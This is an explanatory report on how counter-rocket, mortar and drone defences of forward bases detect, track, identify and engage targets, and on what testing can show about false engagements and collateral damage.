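# Autonomous counter-rocket, mortar and drone defence of forward operating bases: how it works and what testing can establish

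## The threat to forward bases and the systems built against it

Counter-rocket, artillery and mortar (C-RAM) systems warn of incoming munitions or shoot them down. They protect forward operating bases, which are defended military sites close to hostile territory that support an army's operations. The US Army put its first C-RAM system together in 2004 and 2005 for bases in Iraq, and several other countries have since bought or built their own. As drones have become a common weapon against the same bases, armies have added counter-drone systems (C-UAS in US documents), which detect, track and stop uncrewed aircraft.

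An engagement, meaning one attempt to stop one target, lasts seconds. In some modes the system fires live ammunition over a place where soldiers and civilians live and aircraft come and go, without a human decision for each shot. Armies rely heavily on testing to determine whether people can trust such a system not to hurt the wrong person.

### Mortar rounds, rockets and drones

Mortar rounds and rockets are both indirect fire, meaning the crew usually shoots over hills or buildings at a target it cannot see. *Indirect Fire* (Dullum, Fulmer and colleagues, 2017), a technical study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes how each one flies. A mortar is a tube on a base plate. The crew drops a finned round down the muzzle, a charge throws it back out, and from then on only gravity and the air act on it. Ordinary mortars fire only at angles above 45°, so the round climbs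 and falls steeply, almost always at less than 340 m/s, about the speed of sound. An 81 or 82 mm mortar reaches about 5.5 km and a 120 mm mortar about 7 km.

A rocket accelerates while its motor burns and then coasts, usually unguided, along a flatter path than a mortar round's. The two most common calibres, 107 mm and 122 mm, reach about 8 km and 20 km. Dullum and colleagues put the typical error of a single 122 mm rocket at 160 m across the line of fire and 300 m along it, and improvised rockets are less accurate. The C-RAM name also includes artillery, but shells rank lower as a threat. In the briefing *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM) Delivers on Promises and Saves Lives*, Bloodsworth (2009), the test chief of the Army's C-RAM office, expected only "some possible use" of light artillery.

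Errors of that size make a rocket a poor weapon against a single building, but a base is easier to hit. It may be a kilometre or more across, with fuel, aircraft and sleeping quarters close together, so an attacker need only hit somewhere inside the fence. Because the base does not move, the attacker can also choose when to fire. Bloodsworth expected enemies to keep exploiting this weakness of fixed sites, especially large bases, with weapons that defenders struggle to locate. Kenney (2012), in *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*, wrote that soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan had "just seconds to take cover".

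A one-way attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead to its target and explodes on arrival. It is powered throughout its flight, so it can stay low, turn, and approach from any side. *A Decade-Long Struggle to Thwart Iran's Drones Carries Warnings for the UK*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, dates the start of serious US work on counter-drone defence to 2018, after the Islamic State group and Iran-backed militias in Syria began using small drones. In the 2026 war with Iran, larger long-range drones became the main weapon against Gulf states and the US bases there. Kateryna Bondar's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found that drones made up about 71 per cent of the Iranian strikes it counted for 1–8 March. Through August, more than 115 drone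 or missile strikes damaged structures on 26 bases and other sites with US equipment, including at least 30 strikes on Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait, according to an Associated Press analysis published by ABC News, *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (2026). In mid-November, US forces shot down two more attack drones on their way to Bahrain, according to AP's *US military downs 2 Iranian attack drones* (2026).

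### The origin of C-RAM

In June 2004 US commanders in Iraq submitted an urgent request for a system to destroy mortar rounds. The Army validated the request in September, and in November the programme held a proof-of-principle demonstration at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona (Bloodsworth, *C-RAM*, 2010).

Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)* describes how the programme mounted an existing naval gun, the Phalanx, on a 35-ton commercial semi-trailer. US Navy ships use this radar-directed 20 mm gun to defend themselves against missiles at close range. The Army calls the land version the Land-based Phalanx Weapon System (LPWS), and it is also known as Centurion. The naval gun fires solid armour-piercing rounds, which fall into the sea if they miss. To reduce the danger to people on the ground, the land version instead fires shells that self-destruct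 after a set flight if they have hit nothing.

Warning equipment reached Iraq in February 2005. The programme validated the interception function in April, and the gun arrived at one forward operating base in May. It made its first combat intercept in March 2006. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance puts the gun in Iraq as early as summer 2004, but that would be before the demonstration at Yuma, so the official dates are more credible.

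The earliest evidence of this weapon's performance on land comes from the validation test of early 2005, and public accounts of that test are thin. The U.S. Army's handbook entry *Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar (C-RAM)* (2011) records that the system completed testing in April 2005, met the requirement, and reached the field eight months after the request was validated. Bloodsworth adds that the Army Test and Evaluation Command, which is independent of the programme office, took part from the first demonstration onwards, and that no modification went into the field without a safety confirmation and a report on its capabilities and limitations. The Pentagon test office's 2006 entry, *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, called the rapid testing effective and credited the system with reducing casualties, but also found units working with ad hoc organisation and tactics. None of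 these accounts gives the number of rounds in the test, the share that the gun stopped, or how the testers looked for danger to bystanders. The requirement was to destroy mortar rounds. The test office described a wider aim, to attack incoming fire without causing collateral damage or hitting friendly aircraft, and meeting the narrower requirement is weak evidence that the system could do this.

C-RAM is a set of connected parts, most of them older than the programme. The U.S. Army lists seven functions, and four of them make up the defence against a round in flight:

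- **Sense:** radars and other sensors pick up the round and estimate where it came from and where it will land.
- **Warn:** alarms tell people in the threatened area to take cover.
- **Command and control:** software combines the sensor reports with a picture of the aircraft nearby and passes the result to a crew in an operations cell.
- **Intercept:** the gun fires at the round.

Another function is "respond", which means acting against the people who fired. A base need not have every part. By 2009, fifteen bases had equipment to sense and warn but only three had guns, so at most of them C-RAM provided only an alarm with a few seconds' notice.

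Britain and Australia bought the American system. Germany's air force uses MANTIS, which has 35 mm guns. Israel has Iron Dome, which fires guided missiles at rockets, and Iron Beam, which uses a laser at shorter range. Italy's Porcupine links four 20 mm guns to one control post. China's LD-2000, like the LPWS, is a naval gun moved onto land. Ukraine has used Skynex, a German-made gun system, since 2023.

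### The time budget

Every step of an engagement has to fit into the time the target spends within reach. The speeds and distances below are illustrative round figures and assume a target flying straight at the gun.

General Dynamics' *20mm C-RAM* (2017), the maker's sheet for the shell, gives an effective range "beyond 2000 meters", so this section treats 2,000 m as the edge of the gun's envelope. A mortar round falling at 250 m/s crosses that distance in 2,000 ÷ 250 = 8 seconds. Northrop Grumman's *20x102mm Full Ammo Suite Product Brochure* (2023) gives a muzzle velocity of 1,030 m/s for a practice round of the same calibre. At that speed, a shell would cover 2,000 m in 1.9 seconds, but air slows it. To hit a mortar round at the edge of the envelope, the gun must therefore fire at least about 2 seconds before the round arrives there.

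The defenders also lose time at close range, because they do not want to destroy a live munition directly overhead. Suppose they want to hit it at least 500 m away. The table compares the mortar round with a slow drone, with time measured from the moment the target comes within 2,000 m.

| | Mortar round at 250 m/s | Drone at 50 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses the full 2,000 m in | 8 s | 40 s |
| Is 500 m away after | 6 s | 30 s |
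| Shells need, to reach 500 m | about 0.5 s | about 0.5 s |
| Gun must fire by | about 5.5 s | about 29.5 s |

A person who takes three seconds to look at a screen and press a button has used more than half of the time available to engage the mortar round, and has probably lost the chance to fire a second burst. If a radar detects the round early, the crew can do some of the deciding while the round is still out of range. Without air resistance, a mortar round fired at 250 m/s and 45° would stay in the air for about 36 seconds, so even early detection does not leave the crew time to telephone anyone.

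The crew has five times as long to respond to the drone as to a mortar round, but the drone is harder to identify. Very few other objects in the sky move like a falling mortar round, so its path is almost enough to identify it. An object approaching at 50 m/s could be an attack drone, a returning friendly drone, a light aircraft or, on some radars, a bird.

In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan. The next day, officials told the news agency AP that the defenders may have mistaken it for a US drone that was returning at the same time. The later Army investigation gave a different account. The crew told investigators that they had not seen the drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought too distant to matter, according to Ammon News' *Report reveals failures behind attack on U.S. base in Jordan*. In both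 accounts, the target's speed was not the main difficulty. Correct identification might not have saved the base either, because Tower 22 had only electronic jamming to stop a drone. Four months earlier, the Army's regional command had turned down requests for a better radar and for a system that could shoot drones down, as Stars and Stripes (2025) reported.

Extra seconds also do not help if the radar misses the drone. That happened on 1 March 2026 at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where a drone killed six US soldiers, according to the Army review described in Times Republican's *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The review concluded that the Army had done all it could to prevent casualties, but survivors dispute this in ABC News' *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* (2026).

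Defenders can also mistake friendly aircraft for hostile ones, as Kuwait's air defences did in the same week when they shot down three American F-15E fighters. CSIS attributes the error to the difficulty of keeping track of a crowded sky.

### Errors, harm and the human role

A false engagement is firing at something that is not a hostile munition or drone, as happened when the F-15Es were lost. Collateral damage is unintended harm to civilians, friendly forces or property, and here it includes harm from falling rounds and debris. Either can happen without the other. A gun can fire at a bird without causing collateral damage, and debris from a rocket correctly destroyed above a village can still hit a house.

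The human role in an engagement also needs precise terms, and US policy on autonomy in weapons depends on similar distinctions. With a human *in the loop*, the system waits for a person to approve each target before it fires. With a human *on the loop*, the system is operator-supervised, meaning it can engage by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In fully automatic mode, the system selects and engages targets without a human decision on each one. If nobody is watching and able to stop it, the human is *out of the loop*.

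Public accounts often don't make clear which of these arrangements a system uses. MANTIS is described as fully automated, which might mean only that the machine does the tracking and aiming. Kenney describes a human operator who certifies the target before the American gun fires, which puts the human in the loop. The same system can also hold its fire without a human decision, through a built-in condition called an inhibit. Rider (2008), in *Countering capability intercepts 100th rocket, mortar in Iraq*, quotes the programme's director on engagements that the system "automatically aborted" because its shells might have endangered friendly aircraft. An operator on the loop has perhaps half a minute to notice that a supposed drone is a friendly aircraft, but only a few seconds to catch a mistake about a mortar round.

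By late March 2008 the system had made 100 successful intercepts in Iraq. Yarbrough (2013), in *US soldiers increase base defense measures on FOB Shank*, quotes a platoon sergeant at a base in Afghanistan who had worked with C-RAM since 2005: "There were zero cases of civcas [civilian casualties] after nearly 200 engagements in Iraq." The article does not say who checked for casualties outside the base, or how. If the count is right, it is good evidence that the gun did not routinely hurt civilians where the Army used it, but much weaker evidence about accidents that happen once in a thousand engagements or about the risk of using it against drones over a busy port.

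The same difficulty is greater on a test range, because testers choose the targets and control who and what is nearby. Even if a system completes every trial without a false engagement or an injury, they must still work out how far that result applies to its next engagement at a real base.

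## Detecting and tracking incoming rounds and drones

An engagement usually begins with a radar echo. The radar sends out pulses of radio waves, and objects in the beam reflect some of the energy back. The delay gives an object's distance, the direction of the beam gives its bearing and height, and the change in frequency, called the Doppler shift, gives its speed towards or away from the radar. Software combines a series of echoes into a track, which is a running estimate of one object's position and velocity. Every later step, including deciding whether the object is hostile, depends on that track.

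Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)* lists the radars in the American system as the Lightweight Counter Mortar Radar, the older Firefinder radars and a short-wavelength (Ka-band) radar. Two soldiers can set up the AN/TPQ-50 version of the Lightweight Counter Mortar Radar, which covers all directions out to 10 km, according to a description hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The Army bought the larger AN/TPQ-53 to replace Firefinder. It can watch a 90-degree sector out to as far as 60 km, or rotate to cover the full circle out to 20 km, according to the *AN/TPQ-53 (Q-53) Counterfire Radar Initial Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2015) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. The report also gives detailed public figures on how well the radar works.

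### From echo to track

The radar sweeps its beam just above the terrain, so a rising round has to pass through it. The software measures the power received from each small cell of distance and direction. Every receiver produces random noise, so some power is always present, and the software declares a detection only when the power exceeds a set threshold.

Raising a radar's detection threshold reduces false detections but also makes the radar miss more real echoes. In a simple model of receiver noise, the chance that noise alone exceeds T times its average is e⁻ᵀ. With the threshold at 10 times the average, that is about 1 in 22,000, so a radar that checks a million cells in each sweep gets about 45 false detections per sweep. At 14 times the average, it gets about one. If a round's echo fluctuates and averages 20 times the noise, the same increase in threshold lowers the chance of detecting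 it in one sweep from 62 to 51 per cent.

In the next step, association, the software works out which detections belong to the same object. It predicts where a known object should be at the next sweep and looks for a detection nearby. Noise appears at random, so false detections seldom line up along a path that a real object could follow. Designers can therefore set a fairly low detection threshold and let the software discard whatever does not form a path. This takes time, because the system must wait for several consistent echoes before it has a track.

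Association can also fail when real objects are close together. In its June 2015 test, the Q-53 radar had difficulty with mortar rounds that several weapons fired at once. DOT&E suggested that the software may have treated a group of rounds as one larger object, such as an aircraft, and so not reported a threat. The Army's written requirement covered only rounds fired one at a time, but the testers found the problem because they added volleys to make the test realistic. The Army planned a software fix. DOT&E's *AN/TPQ-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar* (2021) reported that an upgraded radar did better than the 2015 version in preliminary tests, though DOT&E could not yet judge its operational effectiveness.

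Once the software has matched the echoes, it still has to smooth out their errors. The usual method is a Kalman filter, which repeats two steps. In the predict step, it moves the last estimate forward in time using the laws of motion. In the correct step, it compares the prediction with the new measurement and moves part of the way towards it:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − predicted measurement)

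The gain, K, depends on how uncertain the prediction is relative to the radar measurement. Suppose the filter predicts a height of 1,000 m and the radar measures 1,020 m. If the radar's error variance (the average squared error) is three times the prediction's, K is 1/4 and the new estimate is 1,005 m. The filter corrects velocity in the same way, even if the radar measures only position.

*UltimateKalman* (2022), a paper on filtering software, includes an example of a projectile in a simulated 120-second flight. The filter receives noisy positions for only 20 seconds in the middle of the flight. It uses them to reconstruct the path, predict where the projectile will land, and estimate where it started.

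### Predicting where a round will land

The same reconstruction works for a mortar round. Since only gravity and the air act on it in flight, its acceleration is

a = g − ½ ρ c |v| v

Here g is gravity, ρ is the density of the air, v is the round's velocity through the air, and c is a drag coefficient that combines the round's shape, size and mass. To predict the impact point, the software starts from the current track and applies this equation in small time steps until the path meets the ground. Running the equation backwards gives the launch point.

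Predicting the impact point accurately requires a drag term. Fresconi, Cooper and Costello, in *Practical Assessment of Real-Time Impact Point Estimators for Smart Weapons*, simulated a 155 mm artillery shell that flew almost 15 km. A predictor that ignored drag overshot by more than 200 m through much of the flight. Rockets are harder to predict while the motor burns, because thrust and drag act in opposite directions and the filter has difficulty distinguishing a strong motor with high drag from a weak one with low drag.

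Even with the right equation, a small velocity error can cause a large error in the predicted impact point. Ignoring drag, an error of 1 m/s in horizontal velocity moves that point by 1 m for every remaining second of flight. A longer track reduces the impact error because less flight remains and the velocity estimate improves. Suppose a radar measures position ten times a second, with a typical error of 10 m. The typical velocity error is about 11 m/s after one second of tracking and about 1.4 m/s after four. For a round with a 36-second flight, the resulting impact error falls from about 380 m to about 44 m.

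Real tracking is harder, because the software must also estimate drag and sometimes thrust. *Impact Point Prediction for Thrusting Projectiles in the Presence of Wind* (Bar-Shalom, Willett and colleagues, 2012) simulated this kind of tracking for three mortar calibres. The table gives the results for an 81 mm projectile with a 37-second flight and no wind. The simulated sensor had typical errors of 10 m in distance and 5 milliradians in angle. At 6.4 km, the angular error is equivalent to about 32 m sideways.

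| Share of flight observed | Time left before impact | Typical impact error |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 31 s | 464 m |
| 20% | 30 s | 427 m |
| 30% | 26 s | 202 m |
| 40% | 22 s | 107 m |
| 50% | 19 s | 48 m |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the simulated sensor never missed an echo and never produced a false one. Wind adds further error if the software has no wind data. With a crosswind and a tailwind of 7 m/s each, the error at the halfway point rose from 48 to 63 m. The increase disappeared when the software had the correct wind data.

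### Warning only the people at risk

If the error in a prediction is known, the system can map the region where the round will almost certainly land. Bar-Shalom and colleagues calculate a 99 per cent region and suggest using it as the "warning zone". If the region does not touch the base, nobody there needs to take cover and the gun need not fire.

*Ancile*, by Maymí and Manz, describes how the warning reached soldiers in the mid-2000s. The counter-mortar radar calculated the launch and impact points within seconds and automatically sent them to command-and-control software, which passed the warning to loudspeakers on the base. Maymí and Manz also built a pager that compared the predicted impact point with its wearer's position and sounded an alarm only if the two were close. They wanted the alarm distance to be as short as possible, to avoid needless alarms, but long enough to allow for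 the blast and for errors in both positions.

In April 2005, the warning pagers were tested during live mortar fire at Yuma Proving Ground. Each pager was assigned a fixed position in one of two impact areas, while the device itself was kept out of danger. Every round but one set off the right pager. In the exception, a shortcut in the distance calculation put the impact point 50 m too far away. The radar had worked, but this later error would have left a soldier without a warning.

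The gun crews also used the predicted impact point to decide which rounds to engage. In *C-RAM system protects deployed service members* (Klevemann, 2008), a battery commander in Baghdad explains that the gun battery was responsible for rounds that "will impact in that gun's defended area". When the crew can ignore a round, it fires one less burst of shells over the base and its neighbours. However, a round that misses the base may still land on a house outside it. Rounds close to the boundary are also hard to sort. If the typical prediction error is 107 m, the system cannot safely ignore a round predicted to land 100 m outside the fence.

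The same commander said that the alarm gave people about 10 seconds to reach a bunker. According to Rider, the system had given more than 1,500 localised warnings by late March 2008. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance puts the number of attacks with timely warning in Iraq and Afghanistan at more than 2,500. Neither figure shows how many attacks the sensors missed.

### Why drones are harder to track

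A drone can steer, so its present velocity does not determine where it will end up or where it came from. A drone flying straight at 50 m/s covers 500 m in ten seconds. If it instead turns with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², about half that of gravity, it ends up roughly 250 m to the side of the predicted position. The filter can still follow it, but must give more weight to each new measurement, which makes the track less smooth. The system also cannot dismiss a drone just because it is heading past the base.

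A drone can fly low enough for hills and buildings to hide it, and the ground also returns strong radar echoes. A small drone's echo is about as strong as a bird's. *An Overview of Cellular ISAC for Low-Altitude UAV* (2024), a survey of drone detection with mobile-phone base stations, adds that birds and drones can fly at nearly the same speeds and along similar paths. A radar that reports every such object will produce many false alarms.

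A radar can distinguish drones from birds by their micro-Doppler signatures. Spinning propellers produce much faster frequency changes in the echo than a bird's wingbeats do. But *μDopplerTag* (2026) points out that classifiers using these signatures need a relatively strong signal. Echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so a classifier that needs an echo 16 times as strong as simple detection does will work only at half the range. If a radar first detects a 50 m/s drone at 4 km, the crew may have to wait 40 seconds, until the drone is 2 km away, before the classifier can help. Identifying a slow target can therefore take up most of the extra time its low speed gives the defenders.

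### Combining sensors

Other sensors can fill some of the gaps. Radio-frequency receivers pick up the signals between a drone and its operator and can sometimes identify the model, but they cannot detect a drone that is not transmitting. Cameras show an object's shape, which is often the best evidence of what it is. They cover a narrow field in detail, so another sensor usually has to aim them, and fog or dust can block the view. Infrared cameras detect heat and work at night. Microphones can pick up a motor or a weapon firing without a clear line of sight, but only over short distances and with a delay. Sound from a drone 1 km away takes about three seconds to arrive, during which a drone flying at 50 m/s moves 150 m.

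Early C-RAM used acoustic, infrared and electro-optical (camera) sensors alongside its radars, according to the Pentagon test office's 2006 entry, *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*. Sensor fusion combines their measurements into one track for each object. The software first matches measurements of the same object, as it does with successive echoes from one radar, then averages them, giving more weight to the more accurate sensor. If one radar has a typical error of 30 m and another an independent error of 40 m, the best weighted average has an error of 24 m. A single camera or microphone array gives a direction but no distance, so the software needs a second one elsewhere, or a radar, to locate the object.

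Walker (2010), in *Army Awards PD C-RAM for Lifesaving Efforts in Iraq*, describes a network of more than 40 sensors across six major bases. Radars at the base under attack had missed many events that a radar elsewhere detected, and the network passed on the warning. The programme also merged feeds from different radars so that each aircraft appeared only once on a screen. Merging errors are a safety risk because a duplicate track of a friendly aircraft may lack the identification attached to the original.

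### Missed rounds and false alarms

The Army required the Q-53 to detect at least 85 per cent of rounds fired singly and to report enemy fire when there was none (a false target) no more than once in 12 hours of operation. In the first operational test, in 2014, the radar reported many times more false targets than allowed, and DOT&E's *Q-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar System* (2014) judged it not operationally effective, partly for that reason. The Army changed the software and repeated the test in June 2015, when crews fired 1,542 rounds and the Army placed one radar near a military airfield.

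| Radar mode | False targets per 12 h, 2014 | Per 12 h, 2015 | Per 12 h near the airfield, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360-degree | 7.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90-degree, normal | 20.6 | 0.7 | 6 |
| 90-degree, short-range | 32.3 | 6.6 | 5.4 |

With a few exceptions, the radar detected about the same share of rounds in both years. For single rounds, it met the 85 per cent requirement or came close. The Army therefore did not get fewer false targets simply by raising the detection threshold, which would also have reduced detections. Better software can improve the trade-off between misses and false alarms, but at any given level of performance, designers can reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

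The airfield results are less reassuring because the false-target rate in normal mode was almost nine times as high there as elsewhere in the same test, and many forward bases have aircraft nearby. The data did not allow DOT&E to link the false targets to particular flights. Testers recorded no false targets in the 360-degree mode, but over only 11 hours of operation, so the true rate could be as high as 1.8 per 12 hours at 80 per cent confidence. Averages can also hide bursts. One radar in short-range mode reported 23 false targets in 1.8 hours, and the testers did not find the cause.

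An operator cannot recognise a false target that looks normal on the screen. C-RAM can reduce false warnings by requiring detections from two sensors, but it will then also miss more rounds. If two radars each detect 85 per cent of rounds independently, both will detect only 72 per cent. At least one will detect 98 per cent, but if either radar can trigger the alarm, false targets from both will trigger it too. With three such radars, at least two will detect 94 per cent, which is a good reason to connect more sensors. The gain is smaller if the radars share a weakness, for example if the same aircraft causes errors in all of them.

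### Drone detection at bases in 2025 and 2026

The 2015 test used projectiles, so its detection rates are weak evidence of how well the Q-53 detects drones. Armies have since started using the same radars against drones as well. SRC's *Multi-Mission Radars*, the maker's page for the AN/TPQ-50, advertises a mode that locates weapons and watches for drones at the same time. Military Embedded Systems' *Counter-UAS capability tested by U.S. Army using Q-53 radar* (2022) reports that the Q-53 supplied the targeting data for a counter-drone interceptor in a test at Yuma that year.

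Many recent changes concern rules and data and apply mainly to bases in the United States. In December 2025 the Pentagon widened the area that base commanders may defend and allowed them to share drone-sensor data with other federal agencies, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon broadens counter-drone authorities in bid to shore up vulnerable U.S. bases*. Sensors often detect small drones only at close range, so shared data could give a base earlier notice. In November 2026 five federal departments agreed on a process for evaluating counter-drone technology before deployment, according to Singsit's *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats* (2026).

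In June 2026 UAS Magazine's *JIATF-401 validates next-generation counter-drone technology at Yuma* reported that a new system called SkyValor had detected, tracked, identified and defeated small drones in an operational test. That is evidence that the system can do this, but a commander also needs to know how often it misses a drone and how often it raises a false alarm.

Records of past sightings could help answer that, but they are often poor. Vincent (2026), in *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge*, reports that the Air Force is spending up to $2 million more on software that compares drone sightings across bases. The head of the company that makes it said troops deployed as recently as 2025 had logged sightings in spreadsheets. She also said that the head of US Northern Command had put incursions at one or two a day, but could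 not say whether drones were becoming more common or more sensors were detecting them.

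## How the software decides what to shoot at

A track shows where an object is and how fast it is moving. Before the system fires, software has to determine what the object is, whether it endangers the base, and whether a shot would endanger anyone else. Some weapons can run this sequence by themselves. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists threat evaluation, firing, kill assessment and cease fire among the automatic functions of the naval Phalanx gun, from which the Army developed the LPWS.

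Armies do not publish the full logic of any one system, but the U.S. Army field manual *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) and the makers' descriptions together imply a chain of eight tests. A real system may run some of them at the same time or in a different order.

| Test | What the software checks | What people set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the object real? | Whether several echoes fit one path | Detection threshold, number of echoes needed |
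| 2. What kind of object is it? | Speed, path, sometimes shape or radar signature | Speed and path limits, or a classifier's training data |
| 3. Does it threaten the defended area? | Predicted impact point, or direction of approach | Boundary of the area |
| 4. Is it friendly? | Coded replies, broadcasts, flight plans | Codes, flight corridors, rules for unknown objects |
| 5. Does an inhibit apply? | Aircraft near the line of fire, state of the weapon | No-fire sectors, safety margins |
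| 6. Which target comes first? | Time left, what each target threatens | Order of priority |
| 7. Which weapon takes it? | Range, ammunition, danger to bystanders | Weapons allowed against each kind of target |
| 8. When does firing stop? | Whether the target is destroyed or out of reach | Burst length, stopping conditions |

Much of the human judgement in a fast engagement therefore comes before the attack. The officer who draws the boundary of the defended area also decides which rounds the gun will ignore, perhaps weeks before an attack. In Kenney's account, an operator on duty still certifies each target. But when a mortar round is falling, the crew has only seconds to notice that a setting is wrong.

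### Recognising a mortar round

Once the system has confirmed a track, the simplest way to classify the object is with gates, which are upper and lower limits on something the radar measures. By public accounts, the naval Phalanx ignores objects that are moving away from the ship or flying outside a speed range that its operators can adjust. Limits this broad are more acceptable at sea because, as Defense One (2025) points out, a ship firing in open water is unlikely to hit a bystander.

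On land, an object's path is better evidence of what it is than its speed alone. An aircraft in level flight has almost no vertical acceleration, because lift balances its weight. A mortar round has no lift, so if we ignore drag it accelerates downwards at 9.8 m/s². Suppose a radar measures height ten times a second, with a typical error of 10 m. After two seconds of tracking, the typical error in the estimated acceleration is about 15 m/s², too large to tell the round from the aircraft. After four seconds it is less than 3 m/s², and the difference is fairly clear. A diving aircraft could briefly match the round's acceleration, but to be mistaken for a round it would also have to match its speed and steep curve.

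The software then compares the predicted impact point with the defended area. According to the U.S. Army manual, the LPWS begins precise tracking only when an object threatens that area. Similarly, the software in Israel's Iron Dome may suggest leaving a missile alone, to save interceptors, if the missile does not threaten particular military or civilian assets, according to SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017). People have to choose those assets beforehand.

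### Why the same tests work less well for drones

Few harmless objects pass the gates for a mortar round, but birds, light aircraft and friendly drones can pass any gate wide enough to admit an attack drone. The acceleration test cannot distinguish them from an attack drone because none of them, including the attack drone, follows a ballistic path.

The impact-point test is also much weaker against drones. A drone flying at 50 m/s that can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s² can turn within a radius of 50² ÷ 5 = 500 m, so almost any drone within a few kilometres of a base could turn and reach it. The test excludes very little if the software treats every object that could still hit the base as a threat, but counting only objects heading straight for the base would miss a drone that approaches indirectly.

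Balloons can be mistaken for threats. In February 2026, US border officials near El Paso, Texas, used a laser borrowed from the Pentagon to shoot down an object that turned out to be Mylar (metallic plastic) balloons, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside a ‘first of its kind’ counter-drone laser test* (2026).

Armies now also use some of the older guns against drones. Army Recognition, a trade publication, reports that C-RAM guns fired at drones attacking the US embassy in Baghdad. A high rate of fire and a fast radar are useful against both drones and mortar rounds. But gates that fit only falling mortar rounds would exclude drones, and widening the gates also admits other slow aircraft.

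### Identifying friendly aircraft

The U.S. Army manual distinguishes two ways to identify an aircraft. Positive identification uses evidence from the aircraft itself, such as its appearance or a radio reply. Procedural identification uses the aircraft's position, height, heading and timing. Crews generally combine the two methods.

The main electronic method for recognising friendly aircraft is identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that they answer automatically. The IFF equipment on the Avenger, an American missile vehicle, sorts aircraft into "positive friend", "possible friend" and "unknown". It has no "hostile" category, because an aircraft that doesn't answer may be a friendly one with faulty equipment. In 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet after classifying it as a missile. The jet's IFF was probably not working, according to CAPSS,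 an Indian air-power institute.

Most airliners also broadcast their identity and position through a signal called ADS-B, which any suitable receiver can pick up without sending a query. This helps the software recognise civilian traffic, but many military aircraft and small drones do not transmit ADS-B.

For procedural identification, planners might tell friendly drone crews to return through a set corridor and height during a set period. The software can then treat a track that follows the plan as probably friendly. This works only if everyone who launches an aircraft tells the defenders. In the second Texas incident that DefenseScoop describes, US troops near Fort Hancock fired a laser at a border agency drone. The agency had launched it without notifying the military task force on the border.

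Some tracks inevitably remain unidentified. What a crew may do about them depends on the weapons control status, which a senior air defence commander sets for a particular area and time.

| Status | Identified as hostile | Unidentified | Identified as friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | May fire | May fire | No |
| Weapons tight | May fire | Only in self-defence | No |
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on orders | Only in self-defence or on orders | No |

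Suppose a friendly drone returns with a broken transponder, the device that answers the IFF query. Under weapons tight, the normal status, the missing reply alone does not permit anyone to shoot the drone down, but it does if the commander changes the status to weapons free. The manual also tells short-range air defence crews to make a positive visual identification of any aircraft, crewed or uncrewed, before they fire, which they can do only with a clear view and enough time.

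### Inhibits

An inhibit can block firing even when the target is certainly hostile, because the shot could endanger something near or behind the target. One common kind is a no-fire sector, a range of directions in which the weapon will not fire. Planners might use one to protect a control tower or a nearby village. Other inhibits depend on where aircraft are, so the software must keep recalculating them as the aircraft and the target move.

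Laser makers have described this mechanism in some detail. Westman (2026), in *Can a Laser Weapon Operate Safely in Civilian Airspace?*, compares the checks to votes. When an operator presses the fire button, the software checks that:

- the laser is pointing away from protected zones;
- it has a proper lock on the target;
- the safety switches and internal parts are in the right state;
- the software's other safety checks have passed.

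The command-and-control system, which combines radar tracks with signals from aircraft, can add its own votes, and a single "no" blocks the shot. In March 2026, an Army laser tracking a practice target shut down when a distant aircraft came within about one degree of its line of sight, according to DefenseScoop. One degree is about 350 m at a distance of 20 km. C-RAM relied on the same principle when it aborted engagements over Iraq to protect friendly aircraft.

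Westman works for AV, which makes counter-drone lasers, and he argues for using them in his article. The logic he describes is sound, but one limit is that an inhibit can respond only to information that reaches it. If an aircraft sends no signal and the radar misses it, the software will not block firing to protect it.

Extra checks also block some safe shots. If five independent checks each wrongly block 2 per cent of safe shots, together they will block 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent. That may be a good trade-off at an American airport, where the drone is probably a nuisance. At a base under attack, people can die if a shot is blocked, so commanders have a reason to narrow the safety margins or switch some checks off, if the system lets them.

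### Choosing a target and a weapon

If several targets pass all the earlier tests, the software or the crew must rank them. A simple rule is to start with the target that will arrive soonest. A better rule also accounts for what each target would hit, since a round heading for sleeping quarters matters more than one heading for an empty field.

Under the U.S. Army manual, each weapon has a sector of fire with a left and a right limit. Within that sector, the crew concentrates on the most threatening target or the one closest to a preset bearing called the primary target line. Dividing the sky this way makes two weapons less likely to fire at the same target while another target gets through.

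A base whose only interceptor is the LPWS has no choice of weapon, but at a base with jammers, guns and interceptor drones, the best option depends on range, cost and what lies below the target. The Army is buying software to help make that choice. Defense-Aerospace's *Anduril Wins Army Counter-UAS Fire-Control Competition* describes a program that calculates how to hit a drone and then "recommends or assigns" a weapon. A person makes the choice when the program recommends a weapon, but may not when it assigns one.

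### Ceasing fire

The LPWS can fire 4,500 rounds a minute, so stopping one second late can put another 75 shells in the air. The software needs to stop firing when there is evidence that the target is no longer dangerous, such as a track that breaks into several pieces or leaves its expected path. It also needs to stop if the target comes too close or a friendly aircraft approaches the line of fire.

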